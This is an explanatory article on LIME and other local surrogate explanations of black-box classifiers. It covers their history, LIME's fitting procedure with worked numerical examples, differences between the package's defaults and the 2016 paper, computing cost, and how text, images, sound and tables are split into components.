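# LIME and local surrogate models as explanations of black-box predictions

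## What is a local surrogate explanation, and why would anyone want one?

A local surrogate explanation accounts for a single prediction by a machine-learning model. To produce one, a program alters the input many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simple model approximates the original only near that input, and its parts serve as the explanation. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

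Suppose an online shop runs a classifier that gives each product review a score between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the review is positive. The review "Great sound, terrible battery" scores 0.30, and the seller asks why. If the classifier were a list of words with a weight beside each, someone could read the answer from the list. Many classifiers can't be read this way. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees on book and DVD reviews. Its inputs are averaged word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words. Someone who inspected the trees would find a great many branching rules about quantities that mean nothing to a person.

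*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) opens with three high-stakes decisions by classifiers, which turn down a loan, reject a university applicant, and select a patient for surgery. It notes that explaining such decisions matters for assigning blame and responsibility in law.

Developers can also use explanations to check whether a model is accurate for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out test posts. The explanation of one prediction attributed it to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The test posts came from the same collection and had the same quirks, so measuring accuracy on them did not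 expose the problem.

### Black boxes and surrogates

The model being explained, written *f*, is called a black box because the method only supplies inputs to it and reads its outputs. A bank's own model is still a black box in this sense, even if the bank knows every line of its code.

Such explanations are post hoc, meaning they are produced after training and don't change the model. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) contrast them with ante-hoc methods, where the developer builds a readable model from the start, such as a small decision tree or a linear regression. The readable model may predict less well, which is the usual argument for keeping the opaque one and explaining it afterwards.

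A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box. It is trained to predict the black box's outputs rather than the true answers, so a good surrogate reproduces the black box's mistakes too. A global surrogate is meant to approximate the black box on every input, while a local surrogate, written *g*, is meant to do so only near one input. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) applies both to the same fraud-detection model. One decision tree covers the model's overall behaviour, while LIME fits a new linear model for each transaction. An auditor reviewing the bank's policy would want the tree, but a customer whose payment was blocked would want the linear model for that transaction.

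### Linear models and four ways to fit them

LIME's usual surrogate is a linear model, which gives each piece of the input a number and adds the numbers up. For the review above, with only the two telling words in play, it has the form

g = b₀ + b₁·(great) + b₂·(terrible),

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if someone has deleted it. The numbers b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients. A coefficient of +0.30 for "great" means that the surrogate's score rises by 0.30 when the word is there. The constant b₀ is the score with both words gone.

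Suppose the black box returns the following scores for the original review and three altered copies. The last two columns show the outputs of two linear models, along with the weights the second one uses.

| Copy of the review | Black box | Least squares | Weight | Weighted least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words present | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.32 |
| "Terrible" deleted | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
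| "Great" deleted | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Both deleted | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

**Least squares** picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the surrogate's scores and the black box's. Here it gives b₀ = 0.55, +0.30 for "great" and −0.50 for "terrible", and the resulting surrogate misses each score by 0.05. No linear model could match all four scores, because it has only one coefficient for "terrible", while deleting that word raises the black box's score by 0.60 when "great" is present and by 0.40 when it is not.

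**Weighted least squares** multiplies each squared gap by a weight before adding them up, so that some rows count for more. With full weight on the original review and little on the most distant copy, which has lost both words, the coefficients become +0.26 and −0.54. The gap on the original shrinks to 0.02, and the gap on the distant copy grows to 0.10. Weights like these make a surrogate local. They also change the explanation, even though the black box and the four copies have not changed.

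**Ridge regression** shrinks the coefficients towards zero by adding a penalty to the sum of squares, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. In the unweighted example, λ = 1 halves them, to +0.15 and −0.25. People accept the shrinkage because it steadies the fit when two pieces of the input nearly always appear together. In that situation, plain least squares may give one a huge positive coefficient and the other a huge negative one.

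**The lasso** penalises the sum of the absolute values instead, which can set coefficients to exactly zero. With λ = 0.8, the coefficient of "great" becomes 0 and that of "terrible" shrinks to −0.10. Ribeiro and colleagues use the lasso only to select a fixed number of words. They then discard its shrunken coefficients and refit the selected words by least squares, which in this example brings "terrible" back to −0.50.

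### Where the idea came from

The practice of fitting a readable model to an unreadable one is two decades older than LIME. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described Trepan, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, because each split divides the training examples further. To avoid this shortage, Trepan generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and uses the network to classify them. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. Craven and Shavlik noted that the procedure did not require the model to be a network.

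They measured each tree's accuracy, the share of test cases it classified correctly, and its fidelity, the share on which it agreed with the network. With at most 15 internal nodes per tree, fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on congressional voting records. On heart-disease data, the network was 84.5% accurate and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. A tree grown directly from the same data by a standard algorithm was only 71.0% accurate.

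But an average doesn't show whether the tree matches the network for a particular patient. In the other 5.9% of heart cases, the tree explains a diagnosis that the network did not make. A bigger tree might agree with the network more often, but Craven and Shavlik conceded that in some domains only a very large one would follow the network closely, and the tree was meant to be readable.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, turned from the whole model to the single case. Their explanation is the gradient of the predicted probability *p* at the input x₀,

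η(x₀) = ∇p(x) evaluated at x = x₀,

a list with one entry per feature. The sign of an entry shows whether a slight increase in that feature raises or lowers the probability, and its size shows how steeply.

Their chemical example is still a good argument for local explanations. They trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict mutagenicity, the capacity to cause mutations in DNA, and computed gradients for 4,512 others. Epoxides, a type of molecular fragment, generally make a compound mutagenic. Almost all the non-steroid compounds with epoxides had positive gradients for that feature, while almost all the steroids with epoxides had gradients just below zero. Chemists already knew that epoxides don't have this effect in steroids. A single importance score for epoxides, averaged over all compounds, would have hidden the exception.

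Baehrens and colleagues note that the gradient is zero where the probability peaks, so their method may give no explanation for the predictions in which the classifier is most confident. Second derivatives can still show which feature matters there, but not in which direction, and they do not help if the probability is flat over a whole region. Gradients also cannot be computed directly for classifiers that return only a label. For these, the team built a global surrogate that estimates probabilities from the labels the classifier gives to nearby training points, and took local gradients of the surrogate instead. On handwritten digits, the surrogate and the classifier disagreed on 2% of test images.

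Another line of work removed features instead of changing them slightly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, began with a fault in earlier methods, which hid one feature at a time and measured the change in the prediction. If a classifier computes the OR of two features and both are 1, hiding either one leaves the result at 1, so these methods wrongly treat both as irrelevant.

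Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy is to consider every subset of features. With both values hidden, the result is 1 in three of the four possible cases, so the expected output is 3/4. Revealing either value raises it to 1, and revealing the other then adds nothing. The two values share the gain of 1/4 equally, so each gets 1/8. They proved that in general this division is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice they estimated the contributions from random samples. SHAP, introduced in 2017 and now the main alternative to LIME, also uses Shapley values.

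LIME combines parts of all this work. Like Trepan, it queries the black box and fits a readable model to the answers, but its queries are altered copies of one input, and the copies nearest that input count most in the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that imitating a classifier near one point is far easier than imitating it globally, as Baehrens's stand-in must. They also complained that none of the earlier methods accounted for readers' limits, so a reader might receive a gradient or a linear model with thousands of non-zero entries.

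### What the 2016 paper asks of an explanation

The first requirement is that the explanation be interpretable, which Ribeiro and colleagues say depends on the reader. A specialist may cope with a small Bayesian network, whereas a layperson will probably do better with a short list of weighted features. Even a linear model is not interpretable if it has hundreds of coefficients, because nobody can take them all in. The items on the list must also mean something to the reader, so LIME separates the features that the black box uses from the interpretable components that the reader sees. For example, the review classifier computes with embeddings, but LIME explains its prediction to the seller in terms of words.

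An explanation must also have local fidelity, which means that the surrogate's outputs match the black box's near the input being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues do not ask for complete faithfulness, because often only the full model could provide it. The two requirements can conflict, because any word dropped to make the explanation easier to read may have affected the score. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a surrogate faithful everywhere would also be faithful nearby. This is true if the surrogate matches the black box closely at every input, but not if it matches well only on average, as the heart-disease tree shows.

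Finally, the method should be model-agnostic, meaning that it can explain any classifier without looking inside. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already argued that users should not have to learn a new kind of explanation each time an organisation replaces its model. A common format also lets a developer compare two models on the same review. However, the surrogate is fitted only to the classifier's outputs for altered inputs, so it can show that the score falls when "terrible" is present, but not how the classifier computes the score or whether the score is right.

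### How widely people use LIME

Knab and colleagues reported that 21,343 papers had cited the 2016 article as of 21 January 2025. Many of those papers probably mention LIME without running it, so citations are a loose measure of use. In May 2025, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 11,890 stars (users' bookmarks) for the LIME package on GitHub and no changes to its code since July 2024. Star History later counted about 12,200 stars.

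Recent papers still treat LIME as standard. *XAI-Arena* (2026) includes it among five widely used explanation methods, and *From XAI to Stories* (2026), citing a 2020 article, names SHAP and LIME as the two most widely adopted for black-box models. In two 2026 reviews that counted actual use, SHAP was well ahead. Of the 36 studies in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, about 21 used SHAP and about 11 used LIME, with some using both. Of the 22 studies that applied explanation methods in *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 used SHAP and one used LIME.

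## How does LIME compute an explanation?

LIME fits a surrogate that has to match the black box near one input and still be short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues write the two demands as a single minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The input is x, the black box is f, and the explanation is ξ(x). G is the family of possible surrogates, such as all linear models or all decision trees, and g is one member of it. "Argmin" means the g that makes the sum in brackets smallest. If the black box predicts several classes, f(x) is the probability it assigns to one of them, and LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class.

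L is the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's outputs move away from the black box's. The term πₓ makes the loss local by giving more weight to perturbed samples that resemble x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. A linear surrogate with 400 non-zero coefficients might have a very low loss, but its Ω would be high.

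This formula leaves G, L and Ω open. Ribeiro and colleagues choose linear models for G and a weighted squared error for L:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The sum runs over the perturbed samples, each of which has two forms. The mask z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which interpretable components remain, and z is the altered input that LIME builds from the mask, such as a review with some words missing. The black box takes z as input, while the surrogate takes only z′. D is the distance between the altered input and the original, and the kernel width σ sets how fast a sample's weight falls as that distance grows.

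Ribeiro and colleagues set the complexity penalty Ω to zero for any surrogate with at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity for all others. With K = 10, an explanation therefore cannot include an eleventh word, however much it would improve the fit. They kept K constant in their experiments but suggested that it could depend on how much a user can handle.

### A two-word review, step by step

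Suppose a review has two words that matter, "great" and "dull", and the black box gives it a 0.6 probability of being positive. LIME starts with the mask (1, 1), which keeps both words, and draws more masks at random. In the article's scheme, LIME first picks how many words to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. Two words allow only four masks, so this example can use them all. A 20-word review has more than a million possible masks, so LIME uses a sample.

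LIME then deletes the words marked 0, sends each altered review to the black box, and records the score. It weights each copy by its distance D from the original review. For text, D is the cosine distance, which equals 1 − √(k/d) for a mask that keeps k of d words. With σ = 0.5, the weights are as follows.

| Mask (great, dull) | Words left | Black box | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | great, dull | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
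| (1, 0) | great | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | dull | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0) | none | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 |

The rest is ordinary regression, with the masks as inputs and the recorded scores as targets, so LIME no longer needs to query the black box.

The regression can use at most K components. Finding the best K exactly could mean fitting a model to every possible subset, and there are almost 16 million ways to choose six words out of 50. Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut they call K-LASSO. It starts with a lasso penalty heavy enough to make every coefficient zero, then relaxes the penalty until K components have entered the model. Weighted least squares then refits the coefficients of those components.

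With K = 2, LIME keeps both words, and the surrogate is g = b₀ + b₁·(great) + b₂·(dull). The last row of the table has neither word, so b₀ = 0.5. The row with only "great" gives b₁ = 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, and the row with only "dull" gives b₂ = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. For the original review, which has both words, g = 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.6. This matches the table, so the surrogate fits every row exactly.

The reader sees a short bar chart, with "great" at +0.4 on one side and "dull" at −0.3 on the other. The surrogate predicts that deleting a word lowers the score by that word's weight, so deleting "dull" should raise the score by 0.3, and the black box does return 0.9 for the copy without "dull". For the negative class, the signs swap because the two probabilities add up to 1.

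### Why the weights make no difference here

The loss is a sum of squared gaps, each multiplied by a positive weight, so it can't fall below zero. The surrogate above has no gaps, so its loss is zero whatever the weights are. No other surrogate has zero loss, because that requires all four gaps to be zero, and three of the rows already fix the three numbers. Multiplying the weight of the empty review by a thousand would still give +0.4 and −0.3.

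This works because the black box is additive on these four copies, meaning that each word shifts the score by the same amount whether or not the other word is there. "Great" adds 0.4 both next to "dull" (from 0.2 to 0.6) and on its own (from 0.5 to 0.9). The black box was not additive on the review about the terrible battery, so the coefficients for that review changed with the weights.

Additivity keeps the coefficients accurate only if the surrogate includes every component that matters. With K = 1, K-LASSO keeps "great" and drops "dull". If all four copies count equally, "great" still gets +0.40, but with the weights in the table it gets +0.52. Copies containing "dull" carry 58% of the weight among copies with "great" and 97% among copies without it. The copies without "great" therefore score badly partly because of "dull", and the surrogate, which has no coefficient for "dull", adds that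 effect to the coefficient of "great".

The one-word surrogate also misses the original prediction, giving the review 0.72 when the black box gave it 0.60. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) calls this difference the anchoring gap and compares LIME with its own linear explainer. LIME's advantage in fitting the black box was largest where its anchoring gap approached or exceeded 1. For a black box that outputs probabilities, a gap of 1 is the whole distance from certainly negative to certainly positive. The paper concludes that LIME's apparent advantage comes from missing the prediction it is supposed to explain. Least squares doesn't require the surrogate to match the black box at x. The original is only one row, and thousands of altered copies can together outweigh it even though it has the highest individual weight.

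### What the released software does differently

The LIME package's documentation describes a method that differs in several ways from the one in the 2016 article. The package's defaults depend on the type of input.

| Default setting | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Most components in the explanation | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine | Cosine |
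| Final fit | Ridge | Ridge | Ridge |

The LIME package runs K-LASSO only if the user asks for it. By default, when the limit is six components or fewer, it uses forward selection, starting with an empty model and repeatedly adding the component that most improves the fit. When the limit is higher, it fits all the components together and keeps those with the largest coefficients, ignoring sign. The default limit for text and tables is ten, so they get the second procedure unless the user changes the settings. For images, the default limit is 100,000, so in practice every superpixel gets a coefficient. The drawing function then picks out five superpixels. By default it picks only those that support the class, so evidence against the prediction does not appear.

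The final fit uses ridge regression with a penalty constant of 1, whereas the article uses plain least squares. With four equally weighted copies, that penalty halves the coefficients, as it did for the battery review. With 5,000 equally weighted copies, spread evenly over the four masks, "great" and "dull" get +0.40 and −0.30 after rounding. The amount of shrinkage depends on the copies' total weight. If each of the 5,000 copies had a weight of only 0.001, together they would count as much as five copies of weight 1, and the coefficients would shrink to +0.22 and −0.17. So a user can request thousands of samples and still get noticeably shrunken coefficients.

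The package also adds a constant to the surrogate. The article's formula, g(z′) = w·z′, forces the surrogate's score to zero when every component is removed. Fitting this formula to the two-word review with equal weights gives "great" +0.73 and "dull" +0.03. The black box scores the empty review at 0.5, and without a constant, the word weights have to account for that score. As a result, "dull" seems to help the review slightly, even though deleting it always raises the score.

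The article and the package also differ in how they measure distance and choose masks. The article proposes straight-line distance between images, but the package uses the cosine distance between their masks, so deleting a large patch of sky moves a copy no further than deleting a small patch of grass. For text, the package follows the article fairly closely: it picks the number of words to delete uniformly at random, then picks that many words at random. For images, it deletes each superpixel with probability one half, so nearly every altered image loses roughly half of its superpixels. About one in 20 altered copies of a 20-word text loses exactly one word, whereas only about one in 52,000 altered copies of an image with 20 superpixels loses exactly one superpixel.

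The article gives specific procedures for words and superpixels. For tables, the package by default divides each numerical column into four bins at its quartiles. A mask entry is 1 when the sampled value falls in the same bin as the input's value. A coefficient then describes the effect of being in a particular range, such as "age between 30 and 45".

Along with the coefficients, the package returns the constant, the surrogate's prediction for the original input, and R². Users can compute the anchoring gap by subtraction, using the surrogate's prediction. R² is the weighted share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It is 1 for the exact two-word fit and 0.64 for the equally weighted version that keeps only "great". Ribeiro and colleagues had recommended showing users an estimate of this kind, because there may be no linear surrogate that fits well. The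 package calculates R² on the same samples it used for the fit, so the score somewhat overstates the quality of the fit when there are few samples and many components.

Other libraries that offer LIME have different default settings. Xplique defaults to 150 samples and a ridge penalty of 2, which would turn the +0.40 for "great" into +0.38 even if every copy had full weight. Interpreto, a library for text models, defaults to 100 perturbed samples. By default, it also explains logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Using logits can change more than the scale of the bars. If the logit is the log-odds of a positive review, "great" adds 1.79 to it when "dull" is present and 2.20 when it is not. The black box is additive in probabilities but not in logits, so the weights affect the coefficients again when LIME explains logits. Readers of a paper that reports "LIME explanations"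 need to know the library and its settings to tell how the coefficients were computed.

### What an explanation costs

Most of the computing time usually goes into querying the black box. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the running time depends on how long one prediction takes and on the number of samples, not on the size of the training set. If a black box takes a tenth of a second per prediction and handles one input at a time, 5,000 samples take more than eight minutes. Because the queries are independent, a model that processes many inputs in parallel can finish much sooner, though the total amount of computation is the same. One set of queries can serve several classes. The image explainer, for example, fits surrogates for the five most probable classes from the same 1,000 altered pictures.

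*Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) gives LIME's complexity as O(S·M), where S is the number of samples and M the number of features. The formula is a fair guide to the time needed to produce the samples, but it omits the time the black box takes to make predictions, which can differ enormously between models with the same number of features.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes. Both times reflect the hardware and code of that year. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) timed LIME on COMPAS, a table of criminal-justice records. An explanation took 0.028 seconds with 50 samples, 0.038 with 100, 0.056 with 200 and 0.113 with 500. The time grew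 almost linearly, by roughly 0.19 milliseconds per extra sample, so the package's default of 5,000 samples would take about one second if the trend held. Variants of LIME in the same comparison took between 0.044 and 1.653 seconds with 500 samples.

LIME is much slower on long inputs, because they need more samples and each query takes longer. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to a neural network that sorts pathology reports, some of them 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). With the default 5,000 samples, the explanation of the same report changed from run to run. The paper reran LIME on hundreds of reports and concluded that about 50,000 samples was close to the minimum for repeatable results, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. When planning to run LIME on long documents, 50,000 samples is probably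 a better starting point than the default.

Computing time also adds up when explaining a whole dataset, because LIME repeats its entire procedure for every input. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compared LIME with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, on a model built with the XGBoost library. LIME was far slower, and the difference grew with the number of inputs and columns. The comparison is useful to people who have such a model, but the two methods rely on different information. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees, which LIME does not, so TreeSHAP cannot explain a model that is available only through its outputs.

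*Green LIME* (2025) also considers the energy that the queries use. Drawing more samples can steady an explanation, but it uses more electricity. The extra is negligible for a single prediction, but a developer usually trains a model once and runs it many times, so running it can use more energy in total than training it. LIME multiplies those runs. A bank that scores 10,000 payments a day and explains each one with 5,000 samples makes 50 million extra queries a day.

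## What pieces of the input does LIME switch on and off?

LIME assigns coefficients to interpretable components rather than to the black box's own features. For example, an image classifier that receives three colour values per pixel takes 270,000 numbers from a 300 by 300 pixel photograph. That would be too many coefficients for a person to read, so LIME explains the prediction in terms of a few dozen patches. Someone has to choose how to divide the image into patches and how it should look when a patch is missing. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) argue that these choices determine which question the explanation answers.

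In *bLIMEy* ("build LIME yourself"), Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) treat LIME as one combination of three interchangeable modules. One translates the input into interpretable components and back, another draws the perturbed samples, and the last fits the surrogate. Their open-source code lets users swap each module separately. To avoid needless randomness, they want every mask to map back to exactly one input. LIME meets this condition for text and images but not for tables.

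### Words in a text

For text, the components are usually the distinct words, so the review "Not bad, not boring" has three: "not", "bad" and "boring". Switching off "not" deletes it in both places and leaves "bad, boring". Because one coefficient covers both occurrences, the explanation can't show whether one of them mattered more.

The mask also does not represent word order. LIME keeps the remaining words in their original order, so it never tests a rearranged review. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same three components, but a black box that uses word order may score them very differently. Neither explanation can attribute the difference to the order. Sokol and Flach suggest using groups of words as components, so that "not bad" is kept or removed as a unit, although the explanation then cannot show the separate effect of "not".

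Many text classifiers accept inputs of any length, so a program can delete a word. But deletion joins the words on either side. If LIME removes "only" from a review that begins "not only good but moving", the review then begins "not good". The classifier's positive score may fall sharply, which would give "only" a large positive coefficient.

The survey of LIME variants by Knab and colleagues describes two alternatives to deleting a word. One is to replace it with a placeholder such as "UNK", which marks where the word was, but the score then depends partly on how the black box handles the placeholder. The other, used in a variant called SS-LIME, is to substitute a word of similar meaning, which makes the altered text read more naturally. However, replacing "terrible" with "awful" may hardly change the score, even if deleting "terrible" would raise it a great deal. A coefficient near zero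 would then mean that the exact wording matters little, though the complaint itself could still matter.

### How to cut up an image

The components of an image are usually superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The LIME package finds them with the Quickshift algorithm by default, and SLIC is a common alternative. Both group pixels only by colour and position, so part of a face may end up in the same patch as the wall behind it.

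The choice of patches can hide what a classifier relies on. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) explains a neural network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. Many of the pages carry an identification code that gives away the type. The paper compares superpixels with plain grids and with boxes that text-recognition software draws around printed text.

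Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important component on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was in the top five on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. They think that SLIC dilutes the code's importance by merging it with the blank paper around it. That can't be the whole reason, because hiding the merged patch hides the code too. SLIC sometimes splits a code across several patches, and then hiding any one of them leaves part of the code visible. The comparison also covers only the pages where text boxes succeeded, so it does not show how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss.

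They also scored the explanations in four ways. Agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs, and R² measures the surrogate's fit. For insertion, they started from a black page and recorded the classifier's confidence as they restored the components from most to least important. For deletion, they blacked out the components in the same order. A good ranking gives a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

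| Components | Agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes plus one background piece | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Text boxes scored best on insertion and deletion. But their insertion score fell from 0.76 to 0.18 when LIME could also switch off the rest of the page, so much of their advantage depended on keeping the background unchanged. With Quickshift, the insertion and deletion scores were almost equal, so the classifier's confidence was low for most of both sequences. Scattered black fragments may have been enough to lower its confidence, however LIME ranked the pieces.

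Telnoff and colleagues credit the improvement in agreement to components that match the structure of the document. But a 4 × 4 grid that cuts through the text gave the most stable explanations, and adding finer grids to the text boxes lowered agreement, to 0.62 for the finest. Having few coefficients to estimate probably helped at least as much as matching the document's structure.

For ordinary photographs, *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces the superpixel algorithm with a segmentation model trained on a large collection of images. Its method, DSEG-LIME, mainly uses Segment Anything (SAM), which can outline both whole objects and their parts. DSEG-LIME discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, so that a car door sits under the car. It assigns any uncovered pixels to the nearest object, and by default LIME switches only the top-level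 objects on and off. For more detail, a user can request a second round, which splits the most important objects into their parts and recomputes importance.

Knab and colleagues tested DSEG on 100 photographs with the image classifier EfficientNetB4. For comparison, they tuned four conventional algorithms to produce about as many pieces as SAM. When they removed the pieces that standard LIME had highlighted, the prediction changed for 72 images with DSEG and for 33 to 44 with the conventional algorithms. When they kept only the highlighted pieces, the prediction stayed the same for 77 images with DSEG and for 79 with Watershed, the best of the conventional algorithms.

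Another test removed pieces in order of importance until the prediction changed, and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Standard LIME scored 1.12 with DSEG, compared with 0.81 with SLIC. Three variants of LIME scored between 0.44 and 0.50 with DSEG, so the poor result may be specific to the standard method. DSEG's explanations were slightly larger than the others, which probably made it easier to change a prediction by removing them.

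In a study using 20 of the images, 87 participants rated how intuitive the explanations were. The DSEG explanations averaged 4.16 out of 5, and those from the next best algorithm averaged 3.25. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works. If a classifier recognises a guitar by its strings, an outline of the whole guitar will look right to a person but won't show which part mattered. Knab and colleagues also warn that conventional algorithms may do better on images where only a specialist can identify the meaningful pieces.

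### What to put in the gap

Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so LIME has to paint something over a missing patch. The 2016 article used grey. The package's default is the patch's own mean colour, which removes texture but keeps the overall colour. A goldfish painted over in its mean colour is still orange, so if a classifier recognises goldfish by their orange, LIME would give the fish a small coefficient even though its colour decided the prediction. A variant called SLICE uses blurring, which also leaves some of the original content in place.

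Sokol and Flach show that painting patches in their mean colour can hide little from the black box. A classifier gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. After they painted every patch but one in its own mean colour, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%. The mean-coloured patches looked like a blurred version of the photograph, and their edges still traced the dog. The surrogate treats these patches as absent, although the black box can still recognise the dog from them.

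Sokol and Flach then hid increasing numbers of patches in 100 photographs, using black, white, four other fixed colours, random colours and mean colours. The mean colours changed the predictions least. The difference grew as the patches became smaller, because small patches are already nearly uniform in colour. All the fixed colours had similar effects. They conclude that users should avoid mean colours. However, they treat any change in the prediction as a sign of lost information, and a black shape could also lower the score by confusing the classifier.

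*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found much less of this confusion in vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and process each one as a token, than in a standard ResNet, an older type of image network. Dropping the tokens of missing patches from a vision transformer reduced the confusion further than blacking out the pixels did. For vision transformers, and for a ResNet retrained on images with missing patches, LIME's explanations highlighted the foreground more often. The paper cautions that such explanations are not necessarily right, because a model may really rely on the background. Both remedies need more than black-box access, since dropping tokens changes how the model receives its input and retraining produces a different model from the one that needed explaining.

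A program can also fill the gap with plausible scenery. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple colour fills on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important patch with any of them. It did rank the plaster first with their method, LILI, in which a neural network called LaMa paints over missing patches to match their surroundings. LaMa can also restore the object that was meant to be removed. In one picture it redrew three rose hips from traces at the edge of the gap. LILI can therefore widen each gap by a few pixels to remove such traces.

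Lindl and colleagues compared LILI with standard LIME on 100 photographs. They cropped each picture to a rectangle around the important patches and scored it on how small the crop was and how confidently the classifier still recognised it. Lower scores are better. LILI averaged −1.82 with gaps widened by three pixels, and LIME averaged −1.63. This average gain is modest, since the middle half of the scores spanned more than a point for both methods.

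LILI's altered images were much closer to real photographs on a standard measure of realism, but its explanations were slightly less stable and took about 12 seconds each instead of four. Lindl and colleagues suggest that stability was lower partly because LaMa's fill for one patch depends on which other patches are missing, while a colour fill does not. For a single puzzling prediction, the extra eight seconds hardly matter, so it seems worth trying both kinds of fill to see whether the important patches change.

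### Sound and time series

For recordings and time series, LIME also requires choosing where to cut the input and what to put in place of the removed pieces. The survey by Knab and colleagues describes audioLIME, which separates a recording into sources such as vocals, piano and drums, then cuts each source into segments. The explanation is audio, so a user can listen to the pieces that mattered.

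For time series, the survey describes LIMESegment, by Sivill and Flach, which uses stretches of the signal as components. They found that the choice of replacement signal strongly affects LIME's performance, and they proposed a more realistic one. Replacing part of a heartbeat recording with zeros, for example, would produce a flat line, which a diagnostic model could classify as a medical emergency.

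### Bins in a table

Table columns such as age and income often already mean something to the reader, but by default LIME still sorts numerical values into quartile bins. Suppose the quartiles of age among a bank's customers are 30, 45 and 60, and LIME explains the risk score of a 38-year-old. The component is then "age between 30 and 45".

This coding loses information in two steps. Sorting ages into bins removes the difference between 31 and 44. Reducing the bins to "same bin or not" then removes the difference between 19 and 75, since both get a 0 in the mask. Suppose that the black box's average risk score is 0.8 for customers under 30, 0.5 between 30 and 45, 0.2 between 45 and 60, and 0.5 above 60. If LIME draws equally from the other three bins, their average is also 0.5. A surrogate with age as its only component would give it a coefficient of zero, even though the score ranges from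 0.2 to 0.8 with age. (Changing only the number of bins can also erase a feature, as theorists have proved.)

The result also depends on how many samples come from each bin. If the under-30s supplied twice as many samples as each of the two older groups, the average outside the applicant's bin would be 0.575 and the coefficient would be −0.075, even though the black box had not changed. Sokol and Flach derive this dependence algebraically and point out that someone could use it to manipulate an explanation.

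Turning a mask back into a real input adds randomness, because the black box needs an actual age, not a range. Sokol and colleagues explain that LIME first draws a bin and then "un-bins" it by drawing a number from a normal distribution fitted to the data in that bin and cut off at the bin's edges. An altered copy that keeps "age between 30 and 45" may therefore have an age of 32 or 44 instead of 38. If the black box treats customers over 40 differently, the same mask will produce different scores depending on the age drawn. With text and ordinary colour fills, a given mask always produces the same altered copy.

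Sokol and colleagues avoid un-binning by drawing complete rows of real values first and working out the bins afterwards. The sampler then has to keep the rows close to the input, because masks no longer do that automatically. It must also find rows that the black box scores differently, or the surrogate will have no differences to model.

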